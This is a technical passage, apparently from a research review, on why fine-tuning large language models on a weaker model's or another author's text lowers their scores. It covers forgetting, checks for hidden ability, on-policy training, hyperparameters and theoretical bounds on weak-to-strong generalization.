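Suppose a model solved 60% of a set of maths problems before fine-tuning and solves 30% afterwards. It may have lost the ability and need retraining. It may still have the ability but no longer use it by default, perhaps because it has learned to write two careless lines instead of a full solution, in which case a better prompt may be enough. Or it may solve as many problems as before but write the answers in a form the scoring program cannot read, in which case the scoring program needs fixing.

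Three checks help to tell these cases apart.

| Check on the fine-tuned model | Ability lost | Ability present but unused | Only the format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same answers with a program that accepts other formats | Little change | Little change | Score recovers |
| Put solved examples in the prompt | Score stays low | Score recovers | Score recovers if the examples show the expected format |
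| Sample many answers to each question | Few problems get even one correct answer | Many problems get at least one | Depends on the scoring program |

Rescoring should come first, because the other two checks need readable answers. For the second check, the original model should get the same examples, since examples can also lower a score. Chandra and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of 500 MATH problems zero-shot but only 35% with four examples.

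Researchers report the sampling check as *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.02 and 100 attempts, this is 87%, so pass@100 can reveal an ability that is too unreliable to use. Pass@100 isn't useful for multiple-choice questions, because 100 random guesses will nearly always include the right option.

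Unrelated benchmarks show how widely fine-tuning has damaged the model's abilities, but not whether those abilities were erased or hidden. None of the checks can prove that an ability is gone, because another prompt might still bring it out.

Some of the largest reported drops are hard to interpret without these checks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy on iGSM rose from 0.184 to 1.000, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 0.419 to 0.031.

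MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten options, so random guessing scores at least about 10%. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option would score well above 3.1%. If the readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most 31% of the answers were readable. The drop still affects anyone using the model, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lost.

Wang and colleagues also trained a copy at a tenth of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This kept accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 0.333 and still brought accuracy on iGSM to 0.930. But accuracy on Countdown, the number puzzle, fell from 0.225 to 0.004.

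In one example, the task was to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The original model found 77 + 56 − 55. The fine-tuned model defined variables as the iGSM solutions do and answered (55 + 56) × 77, which is 8,547. Its final answer was still in the required format, so more lenient scoring would not have helped.

Wang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but their later results suggest that most of the ability had survived. They trained the same model further on medical calculations, after which it scored 0.003 on Countdown. They then trained it on instruction following, and its Countdown score rose to 0.170, about three quarters of the original. The instruction-following examples are unlikely to have taught it to solve number puzzles. They probably weakened its tendency to treat every problem as an iGSM problem. Its MMLU-Pro score also recovered, from 0.299 to 0.368. This is only one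 sequence of training runs, but the recovery without relevant practice is good evidence that the ability had been hidden.

A similar habit may explain a result in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points across the models tested. In one Qwen3-8B model, fine-tuning for nutrition questions cut the share of non-food queries that the model acknowledged as unrelated to food from 99.6% to 10.7%. The model may still be able to recognise these queries but respond to every query as if it were about food.

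Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, repeatedly sampled answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after fine-tuning on MATH. Accuracy with one answer rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, but pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, rose only from 62.0% to 66.0%. The model's answers to a given problem also became much less varied. Reinforcement learning gave a similar single-answer score, 63.5%, but a higher pass@100, 73.9%. By these figures, fine-tuning mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

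However, the fine-tuned model's majority-vote accuracy, 68.0%, is higher than its pass@100. The two numbers cannot come from the same 100 samples, because the most common answer to a problem can be right only if at least one sample is right.

Putting the same four Gemma solutions in the fine-tuned Llama 2 70B's prompt would help explain its 27-point loss on GSM8K. If the model then scored close to its original 56%, training would have hidden its ability rather than erased it.

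### Why unfamiliar text changes a model more

Fine-tuning raises the student's internal score for each token in the training text and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Averaged over many texts, the push on a token's score at a given position is

q − p

where q is how often the writer uses that token there and p is the student's probability for it. Suppose the student continues a sentence with "therefore" 90% of the time and "so" 10% of the time, while the supervisor writes "therefore" 40% of the time and "so" 60%. The average push is −0.5 on "therefore" and +0.5 on "so", even though neither word is a mistake.

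If the student wrote the text itself, q equals p and the pushes cancel on average. Unfiltered on-policy data therefore has little effect at the start of training, apart from random fluctuations. This fits the small change Yang and colleagues saw when they trained Llama 2 70B on all of its own solutions, right and wrong. The model scored 58.6% after this training, compared with 56.5% when prompted.

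The usual measure of the distance between two writers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

where the sum runs over every possible output y. It is zero when the two distributions match and about 0.75 in the example with "therefore". Supervised fine-tuning minimises this quantity, up to a constant that training cannot change. Khan and colleagues call it *policy-label divergence*. With only one reference answer per question, they estimate it as the average of −log p over reference answers that the student has not trained on.

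Training only on the student's own correct solutions pushes it toward correct answers while keeping the training text close to what it already writes. If the student solves a problem with probability a, the divergence between its correct solutions and its solutions in general is exactly −log a, measured over the whole solution rather than per token. That is 0.69 for a problem it solves half the time and 2.3 for one it solves a tenth of the time.

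Text by another author can be much less probable under a model than the model's own text. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the log-probability that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to solutions of the same problems. The average was −128 for the model's own correct solutions and −193 for expert solutions. Part of the difference may come from length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text.

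Most of the damage may come from a small share of tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) focuses on "confident conflicts", where the model gives a high probability to one token but the training text contains another. Training on these tokens causes large updates, which can overwrite features that other tasks depend on. When the researchers left these tokens out of the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks.

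The training labels in that study were correct. A weak supervisor's mistakes will often create the same kind of conflict, as when Gemma leaves out a doubling that Llama would have included. A harmless but unexpected layout can also create one. Large updates alone therefore do not show whether errors or style are hurting the student.

Reinforcement learning avoids many of these conflicts because the model learns from its own samples. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning as minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), where q is now an ideal model that keeps its old knowledge and does the new task. They illustrate the difference with bell curves, one for the old knowledge and one for the new task.

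When the model had only one curve to move, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under fine-tuning and 0.70 under reinforcement learning in order to cover 90% more of the new task. When it started with two curves, one covering the old knowledge and another that could move to the new task, it lost 0.12 under fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that the second case is closer to a real language model, whose outputs also cluster in more than one place. The simulation has only a handful of adjustable numbers, so it suggests a mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect in a language model.

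### The model's own text against other authors' text

Two studies of maths and code compared training a student model on text written by others with training it on text it had mostly or entirely written itself. The table gives average scores, in percent, over five benchmarks for Zhao and colleagues and eight for *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026).

| Study and student | Before training | Other authors' text | Mostly or entirely own text |
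|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.41 | 11.39 | 19.14 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.67 | 23.23 | 30.33 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.8 | 50.0 | 54.3 |
| He and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.4 | 46.7 |

The first row is the closest parallel to the weak-to-strong losses, because training on maths solutions made the model worse at maths. The model's score fell on all five benchmarks, even though the solutions came from a standard collection of worked answers rather than a weak model.

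Zhao and colleagues then replaced most of the expert solutions with Llama's own. Llama attempted each of 48,000 problems up to ten times, and for 26,947 of them they kept one of its correct solutions. For another 16,335, Llama succeeded after reading the expert solution, when told to explain the reasoning in its own way. They kept the expert solutions for the remaining 4,719. With the same questions, the score after training was 7.75 points higher.

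Those scores are averages over 16 answers, sampled with considerable randomness. A model that now spreads its probability over more possible wordings could score lower under such sampling even if its most probable answer were as good as before. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model performs worse in ordinary use than that it has lost ability.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Its average score barely changed, but it fell from 61.8% to 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 9.8% to 7.3% on AMOBench, a set of olympiad problems. Training the model on its own correct solutions to the same questions raised the two scores to 68.0% and 11.3%.

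Chen and colleagues tested how training a model on one task affects its other abilities. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, each on one of three tasks: Countdown, instruction following, and the general-knowledge test MMLU. For each task, they compared fine-tuning on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on the student's own correct answers, and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered scores on the other tasks more than reinforcement learning did. When the task was instruction following, fine-tuning on the 70B model's answers improved performance on it more than reinforcement learning did, but lowered scores on the other tasks more than fine-tuning on the student's own answers.

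Training the student on its own text did not prevent forgetting when all of that text was generated before training began. The student's outputs change after some updates, so the text is no longer fully on-policy. Generating fresh text at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) reduced forgetting substantially.

Wang and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on iGSM and then used Countdown to measure what it retained.

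| Training text | iGSM | Countdown | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.184 | 0.225 | 0.419 |
| Dataset's solutions | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Dataset's solutions, low learning rate | 0.930 | 0.004 | 0.333 |
| Own correct solutions | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.386 |
| Own correct solutions, regenerated during training | 0.294 | 0.290 | 0.377 |

On-policy text looks far safer here, but the model also learned far less from it, and a method that barely changes the model will do little damage. A fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well, and no two rows with different authors come close to that.

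Text written by other models can also be familiar to the student. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers from several models, kept the correct ones, and chose for each question the answer to which the student gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on maths and programming tests after training on this selection, and 38.8% after training only on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the models. This selection rule may favour short answers, because length affects log-probabilities. High-probability text is also not always useful for training. Li and colleagues found that students had lower training loss on DeepSeek's solutions but learned less from them.

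Chandra and colleagues tried to make training solutions more familiar to the student model without changing their content. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model paraphrased human solutions to MATH problems. Gemma 2 2B reached 20% after training on the paraphrases, compared with 17% on the originals, and the 9B version gained 7 points. But the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar to the student: its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. In the example they print, the paraphrase also introduces its result with "The final answer is", the wording specified in the prompt, while the human solution does not. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier for the scoring program to read.

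### How a correct teacher's style can cause errors

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning a style can by itself cause wrong answers, even if every training example is correct. The proof uses a simple classifier that picks the one token with the highest score. Several tokens express each of two possible meanings, and each token's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style.

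In an invented example, a model can answer a question with "yes" or "yep", or with "no" or "nope". On a question from an old task, the correct answer is no, and the model gives both wordings of no a score of 1.0 and both wordings of yes a score of 0.8. The model is then trained on a new task, where the teacher is always right, always writes "yes" when the answer is yes, and otherwise alternates evenly between "no" and "nope". If this training adds 0.5 to the score of "yes" on questions that resemble the new task, and the old question is one of them, "yes" now scores 1.3 there and beats "no". Learning to prefer "yes" to "yep" has made the model answer the old question incorrectly.

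The proof assumes that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, as in this example. It also assumes that the new task's questions are off-centre, so that an average question pushes the style scores in some direction, and that the model starts out doing the old task perfectly with no style preferences. The proof covers an early stretch of training. Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning causes no errors, because it rewards every correct wording equally.

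The result shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is large in a language model, which has many layers and writes long texts. In the pirate experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned the pirate voice from refined answers while its content scores stayed close to the original model's or rose above them, which suggests that the effect can be small in practice. However, the refined answers were on-policy, so they may have created fewer conflicts than correct pirate answers by another writer.

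### Learning rate, epochs and LoRA

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that forgetting depends heavily on the training settings, not only on unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct examples of science questions, tool use and legal reasoning, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). They then tested nine abilities the model already had, including maths, code and refusing harmful requests.

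On tool use, two settings scored within 1.03 points of each other, but the gentler one kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On science, the setting with the best science score did 2.2 points better there, but 7.1 points worse elsewhere, than the setting chosen for both goals together. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the experiment where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from fine-tuning, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. A gentler setting matched reinforcement learning on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere.

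Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate on the student's own text. This reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same target score, even with ten epochs instead of two. They compared only two learning rates, while the later study searched more widely and also varied the batch size. The later study is therefore better evidence of how much forgetting can be avoided, at least for the tasks it covers.

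Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with an on-policy method, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the reference answer. The on-policy method still had an advantage on legal reasoning. When older abilities were allowed to fall by no more than 3 points, it gained 18.5 points and ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3. The two were about equal on science and tool use. Unfamiliar text seems to make forgetting more likely and harder to prevent through tuning, but does not make it inevitable.

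Most of the forgetting was in tasks that require written answers, while scores on multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. This could mean that fine-tuning hid the ability or changed the answer format, but Joshi and colleagues leave that question open and suggest testing the same knowledge in both forms. Khan and colleagues, however, found that training on MATH lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 66.9% to 45.2%.

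That experiment also shows what longer training costs.

| Updates | MATH accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Loss on held-out MATH solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 66.9% | 1.88 |
| 500 | 52.5% | 59.1% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 52.3% | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 61.2% | 49.5% | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 45.2% | 0.98 |

Over the last 3,000 updates, the model gained 1.2 points on MATH and lost 4.3 on ARC-Challenge, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the drop. Khan and colleagues link the collapse to the rise in held-out loss after update 1,000. But two thirds of the drop on ARC-Challenge, 14.6 points, came before then, while the held-out loss was still falling, so stopping when that loss was lowest would not have prevented it. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that severe forgetting starts early in training, so training for fewer epochs would not prevent it. They could not tell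 good runs from bad ones by the training loss or by how much the weights changed, so they had to test the older abilities directly, although three of the nine tests were enough to choose the same settings as all nine.

Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA, so it is unclear whether it would have helped. They cite a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues whose title summarizes its finding, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. As with on-policy text, a fair test would compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal gains on the new task. Llama 2 70B still lost 27 points when it was fine-tuned with LoRA on Gemma's solutions. LoRA does leave the original weights unchanged, so a developer can recover the original model by removing the learned correction.

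A very low learning rate wastes a chance to improve when the training data is correct, but when the data comes from a weaker model, it also keeps the student from learning that model's errors. At a rate of zero, the student matches the original model under the same prompt, so a large loss from plain fine-tuning on such data is always avoidable in principle. It remains uncertain whether any setting produces a gain.

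### Unfamiliar text or weak text

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on correct or expert data. It shows that training on unfamiliar text can harm a model, so unfamiliar text is a plausible cause of the weak-to-strong losses that remain after wrong answers are removed. It doesn't show that text is harmful because a weak model wrote it.

In theory, weak supervision could damage a model's existing abilities less than standard fine-tuning does. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study small two-layer networks that learn to score outputs. In their setting, a student trained by a weak model that specialises in one task keeps its features for other tasks, while standard fine-tuning destroys them if they overlap with the features for the new task. However, their student learns from scores, so it never has to imitate a weak model's writing.

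Chandra and colleagues come closest to separating familiarity from correctness. They trained Gemma 2 2B on several kinds of solutions to MATH problems and recorded its initial training loss, which is lower for more familiar text.

| Solutions | Starting loss | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 0.86 | 17% |
| Gemma 27B, correct final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Gemma 27B, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
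| Gemma 27B, thoroughly flawed on purpose | 0.59 | 8% |

Correct solutions scored 6 points higher when they were more familiar, but deliberate flaws lowered scores by 15 points among equally familiar solutions. Familiarity therefore doesn't prevent a drop in scores if the reasoning is bad enough.

They also trained student models on solutions the students had written themselves. Llama 3.1 8B reached 23% after training on its own correct solutions, 20% on its own wrong ones and 19% on human ones. The comparison is rough because there were 3,497 correct solutions by Llama and 7,500 by humans. More importantly, none of the solutions came from a source weaker than the student.

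To separate the causes, an experiment would need text from at least three authors: the strong student itself, a weak supervisor, and a capable writer whose text is as unfamiliar to the student as the supervisor's.

1. Find questions that all three have answered correctly, and train a separate copy of the student on each author's solutions. Match the sets for number, length and answer format, and match the supervisor's and the capable writer's solutions for starting loss.
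2. Repeat the training with wrong solutions by the same authors to a second shared set of questions.
3. Train every copy with a range of learning rates, and compare copies with the original model on the target task and on unrelated ones.
4. Apply the checks for changed format and hidden ability to every copy whose score falls.

If correct solutions by the supervisor and by the capable writer do equal harm, and the student's own correct solutions do none, unfamiliarity is the cause. If the supervisor's solutions do more harm than the capable writer's, the cause is something else in the supervisor's writing, such as shallow methods or skipped steps. The second step measures how much harm wrong answers do for each author separately.

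No published experiment appears to combine these conditions. Yang and colleagues compared a weak model's text with the student's own, but did not include text from a capable model that was equally unfamiliar to the student. Correct text from a weak model may not always do harm. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, a 7B student gained 9 points on MATH from a 0.5B supervisor's correct solutions. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the supervisor's text may have been unusually familiar to the student.

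## What theory predicts

Some theorems guarantee that a strong student will outperform its weak supervisor. Another shows that plain fine-tuning on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of weak data can remove. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the student can represent and where it starts. Most of them don't compare the fine-tuned student with the same model when prompted.

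### The strong model as a mixture of concepts

Somerstep and colleagues treat the strong model as a mixture of *concepts*, or ways of answering, such as an ordinary assistant's voice and a pirate's. A question x is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and an answer is a single number. Each concept k has a vector βₖ, and its answer is the dot product βₖ·x plus random noise. Before training, the strong model uses concept k with probability αₖ. The aim is to train it to always use the target concept, whose vector is β*.

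The weak supervisor always uses the right concept but gets the content wrong, as Falcon did when it answered in a pirate's voice but named the wrong actor. Its vector w therefore differs from β*. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The overlap (dot product) of w with β* is between 0 and 1, and w has no overlap with any other concept vector.

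Fine-tuning fits one vector to the weak answers, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the untrained model's average vector, s = Σ αₖβₖ. The penalty represents whatever keeps a fine-tuned model near the original, such as training for few epochs or changing only some of the weights. With plenty of data, and η in suitable units, the student ends up at

(w + ηs) / (1 + η)

which lies on the straight line between the supervisor and the untrained model. At η = 0 the student copies the supervisor, and as η grows it stays closer to where it started.

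Proposition 3.2 in the paper gives a minimum for the student's error:

error ≥ [‖w − β*‖² + η²‖s − β*‖² + η(1 − α*)(1 − w·β*)] / (1 + η)²

Here α* is the target concept's original weight, and error means squared distance from β*, which is three times the expected squared error on a random question. The proof replaces 2η with η in the last term of the exact expression, so the bound is correct but lower than it needs to be.

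A stronger pull towards the original model reduces the copied errors but also preserves that model's tendency to use the wrong concept. This fits the persona results, where mixing GPT-4o-mini's own answers into the training data preserved its accuracy but weakened the pirate voice. More weak data doesn't help, because the supervisor and the untrained model are each wrong in a consistent direction. If the supervisor's errors are only random noise around the right answer, they average out, and a student trained without the pull reaches the target, though it needs more data than it would with correct answers.

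### A worked example

Suppose two concepts have equal weights. The target is (1, 0, 0) and the other concept is (0, 1, 0). The supervisor's vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8). It has length 1, an overlap of 0.6 with the target, and no overlap with the other concept.

| Model | Vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, or a student that copies it fully | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Untrained strong model | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
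| Student halfway between them | (0.55, 0.25, 0.4) | 0.425 |
| Strong model with a prompt that raises the target's weight to 0.95 | (0.95, 0.05, 0) | 0.005 |

The halfway student's error is 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.4² = 0.425. Proposition 3.2 gives a minimum of 0.375. This student has a lower error than both the supervisor and the untrained model because it has half of each one's faults. The best point on the line is a third of the way from the untrained model to the supervisor, with an error of 0.4. Beyond two thirds of the way, the trained model is worse than the untrained model without a prompt.

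Even the best fine-tuned student has 80 times the error of the prompted model. Training can therefore improve on the unprompted model and still give worse results than prompting, as it did when Llama 2 70B was trained on Gemma 2B's maths solutions. No choice of η changes this, because a prompt moves the model along a different line, from the untrained average towards the target itself.

The examples in the prompt can come from the weak supervisor. In this theory, the strong model uses them as evidence about which concept to apply, giving more weight to concepts that explain them well. If the noise has a variance of 1, each weak example in the worked case adds on average 0.2 to the log odds of the target. Moving from even odds to 19 to 1 then takes about 15 weak examples, compared with about 9 perfect ones. The supervisor's errors make the model slower to identify the concept, but they don't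 enter its answers. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the wrong concepts' weights shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows, and their guarantee for refinement uses this result.

The proof assumes that the strong model treats the examples as independent and that the supervisor's vector has no overlap with the wrong concepts. A supervisor that repeats a popular misconception might break the second assumption, because the strong model's training data also contains the misconception. The examples could then raise the weight the strong model gives to the wrong concept.

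The table also treats each model's answer as an average, but a language model samples one answer at a time. The untrained model picks the wrong concept half the time, and each wrong pick has a squared error of 2. Its expected error per sampled answer is therefore 1.0 (ignoring noise), which is worse than the 0.8 from copying the supervisor. The prompted model's expected error is 0.1. Prompting still has by far the lowest error, but the ranking of the untrained model and the copying student depends on whether one measures the error of the average answer or of a sampled one.

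*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* extends the framework to more general mixtures, including one in which each concept generates text token by token. It proves the lasting error of weak training only for regression, where answers are numbers, and argues that the same intuition applies to text. It also describes a procedure that would in principle reach the target but may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

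### When the student must beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, pretraining gives the student a fixed internal representation of each input, and fine-tuning only chooses a function on top of it. This is what happens when researchers freeze a network and train its last layer. The set of available functions has to be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. It also has to contain the correct function. If the student then minimises the squared difference between its answers and the supervisor's,

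student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where *misfit* is the mean squared difference that remains between the two models' answers after training.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the point in the convex set that lies closest to the supervisor. A small step from there towards the correct function stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's error is then at least the sum of the student's error and the misfit.

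In the worked example, suppose the student's representation lacks the third coordinate, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's (0.6, 0, 0.8) is (0.6, 0, 0). The misfit is 0.64 and the student's error is 0.16, which add up to the supervisor's error of 0.8. The student improved on the supervisor because it could not copy the error in the third coordinate. If the student can represent all three coordinates, it copies the supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the student does no worse than the supervisor.

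The student's starting point does not appear in the bound, because training leads to the same closest point wherever it begins. Training the untrained model moves it to (0.6, 0, 0) and reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.16. But if a prompt had already brought the strong model to (0.95, 0.05, 0), the same training would raise its error from 0.005 to 0.16. The gain over the supervisor is 0.64 in both cases. To guarantee a gain over prompting, the misfit must be at least the supervisor's error minus the prompted model's error, which is 0.795 here.

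The guarantee is also only approximate in practice, because the theorem has extra error terms when data is limited and the representation does not quite contain the correct function. Charikar and colleagues trained a strong model on the predictions of each of eight weaker models about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Without the extra terms, the bound on error was too low for all eight students. The student with the lowest bound, 0.90, did have the lowest error, 1.07.

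Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn the inequality into an exact equation for linear students of this type. The gain over the supervisor equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the error the student would have even with correct labels, so the gain can be negative. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisor answers and trained student, but different correct answers. The student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other, so nobody could tell from unlabelled data whether the student had improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai add that a nonzero starting point needs separate treatment and that their analysis does not hold for nonlinear fine-tuning. Both conditions apply when researchers fine-tune a whole language model.

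Language models usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, 2025) extend the bound to classification, but only for a student that minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖q), where p is the student's distribution and q the supervisor's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, 2025) prove a similar result, but their proof does not carry over to cross-entropy.

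The reversed loss encourages the student to concentrate on answers that the supervisor considers likely, instead of covering everything the supervisor might write. Applying it to whole texts would require sampling from the student and computing the supervisor's probability for each sample, and a file of weak outputs does not contain those probabilities.

### Pretraining and the length of training

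*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the student's starting point. In its setup, the correct answer depends on the input only through one hidden direction in a space of d dimensions, and the supervisor uses a flawed approximation of that direction. When d is large, a randomly initialised student has almost no alignment with the correct direction. Adapting an earlier theorem, the paper shows that such a student makes essentially no progress when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if it is trained on correct answers.

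They model pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, weak training starts in a region where the pull towards the right answer can outweigh the supervisor's bias. After long training, the student's expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most about

2φ²/μ² + a term for the noise in the updates

where φ limits the supervisor's bias and μ measures the strength of the correct pull. The result describes an early improvement followed by a plateau. It doesn't rule out harm to a student that starts closer to the target than the plateau, which is the situation of a strong model that already does well with a prompt.

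The bound guarantees that the student beats its supervisor only when the supervisor is outside the favourable region, where the supervisor's error is larger than the bound allows for the student. Inside the region, the same inequalities imply that the supervisor's squared distance is at most φ²/μ², half of the first term in the student's bound, so the theorem does not determine which has the smaller error.

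Yao and colleagues also tested students taken from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models of about a billion parameters supervised them in predicting preferences between chatbot replies. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform their supervisor. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off. The experiment trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model, so it could not erase anything the model had learned in pretraining, and the paper compares the students with their supervisors rather than with prompting.

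Several analyses predict that too much training on a weak model's outputs does harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a linear student that has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained to fit the teacher's answers exactly. In general, the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of examples, because too few provide too little signal and too many pass on the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than its teacher, extra examples can help instead, provided that the number of features is what limits copying. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that, with abundant data, gains over the teacher appear early and then shrink with overtraining. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, long training likewise moved good students back towards the supervisor's error.

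### A proof that other abilities survive

In Awano and Suzuki's proof, the strong model is a two-layer scoring network with a separate group of neurons for each of several tasks. The correct score is a sum of one part per task, each depending on one direction in the input. Pretraining has identified a smaller space of s dimensions that contains each task's direction, but not yet the exact direction for the task being taught. The weak supervisor specialises in that task and represents its direction almost exactly.

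In this weak-to-strong setup, the strong model generates inputs, nearly all relevant to the target task, and the supervisor scores them. The algorithm limits extreme scores and applies a nonlinear formula before using them to update the network. Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the target task's neurons align with the right direction after a number of steps that grows roughly as s^1.5 and doesn't depend on the size of the full input space. Neurons for other tasks largely keep their directions if they had little overlap with the target task's space and those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the score.

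For comparison, they analyse standard fine-tuning on correct scores for the target task, with inputs spread over the whole space. Neurons that serve similar tasks then turn towards the target direction before the target's own neurons have learned it, so the network loses the directions it had learned for those tasks. This can happen when two tasks are more similar than two random directions in the smaller space would be.

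A simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and two related tasks agreed with the proof. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, target neurons that started with enough alignment reached about 0.95 alignment with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for the other task kept an alignment near 1.0 with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, the other task's neurons drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction over 20 million steps, and the target neurons had still not finished learning.

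The two methods differ in their inputs, in the source of their scores, and in how they transform those scores. The advantage does not come from the labels being weak, because a supervisor with almost no error also satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and its scores would protect the student's other abilities just as well. The student's claimed advantage over its supervisor is that it also keeps abilities the supervisor never had. The theorem does not show that the student beats the supervisor on the target task, because the supervisor's error limits how accurately the student can learn the direction.

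The proof covers only the network's first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that training the second layer in the usual way would push the output weights of the other tasks' neurons towards zero, because the supervisor gives no signal for those tasks. The network would still contain the right directions but would no longer use them. They suggest that penalizing changes to the second layer might prevent this.

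### Which assumptions fit generated text

Somerstep et al. and Charikar et al. differ mainly in whether they assume the student can copy the supervisor's mistakes. Fitting the weak answers passes the mistakes on if the student can represent them, and filters them out otherwise. The table compares this and other assumptions with plain weak fine-tuning on written text.

| Assumption | What follows in theory | Plain weak fine-tuning on text |
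|---|---|---|
| The student cannot represent some of the supervisor's errors | The student beats its supervisor | Doubtful when much of the model can change, since a large model can learn to write most texts that a small one writes |
| The student can represent them, and they follow a pattern | Fitting the weak answers closely passes the errors on | Often true, as with a supervisor that overlooks the word "twice" |
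| The strong model already has the target concept, and examples identify it | Prompting can beat fine-tuning on weak answers | Plausible for school maths and personas, less so for tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data |
| The student starts far from the target | Training can help at first | Sometimes true of a pretrained model with a bare prompt, less often of a model with good examples in its prompt |
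| The supervisor scores the strong model's own samples | Other abilities survive | False, because the supervisor writes the training text |

The misfit bound assumes that the student has finished minimising its loss, so it does not cover the protection against copied mistakes that comes from short training or a low learning rate. Freezing most of the network comes closer to the theorem's conditions, but the known proofs still do not cover cross-entropy loss in the direction used for text.

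The mixture model fits the GSM8K results with Llama 2 70B better than the misfit bound does. It predicts the pattern Yang and colleagues found, in which the fine-tuned student's score follows the supervisor's, while the prompted score depends much less on who wrote the examples.

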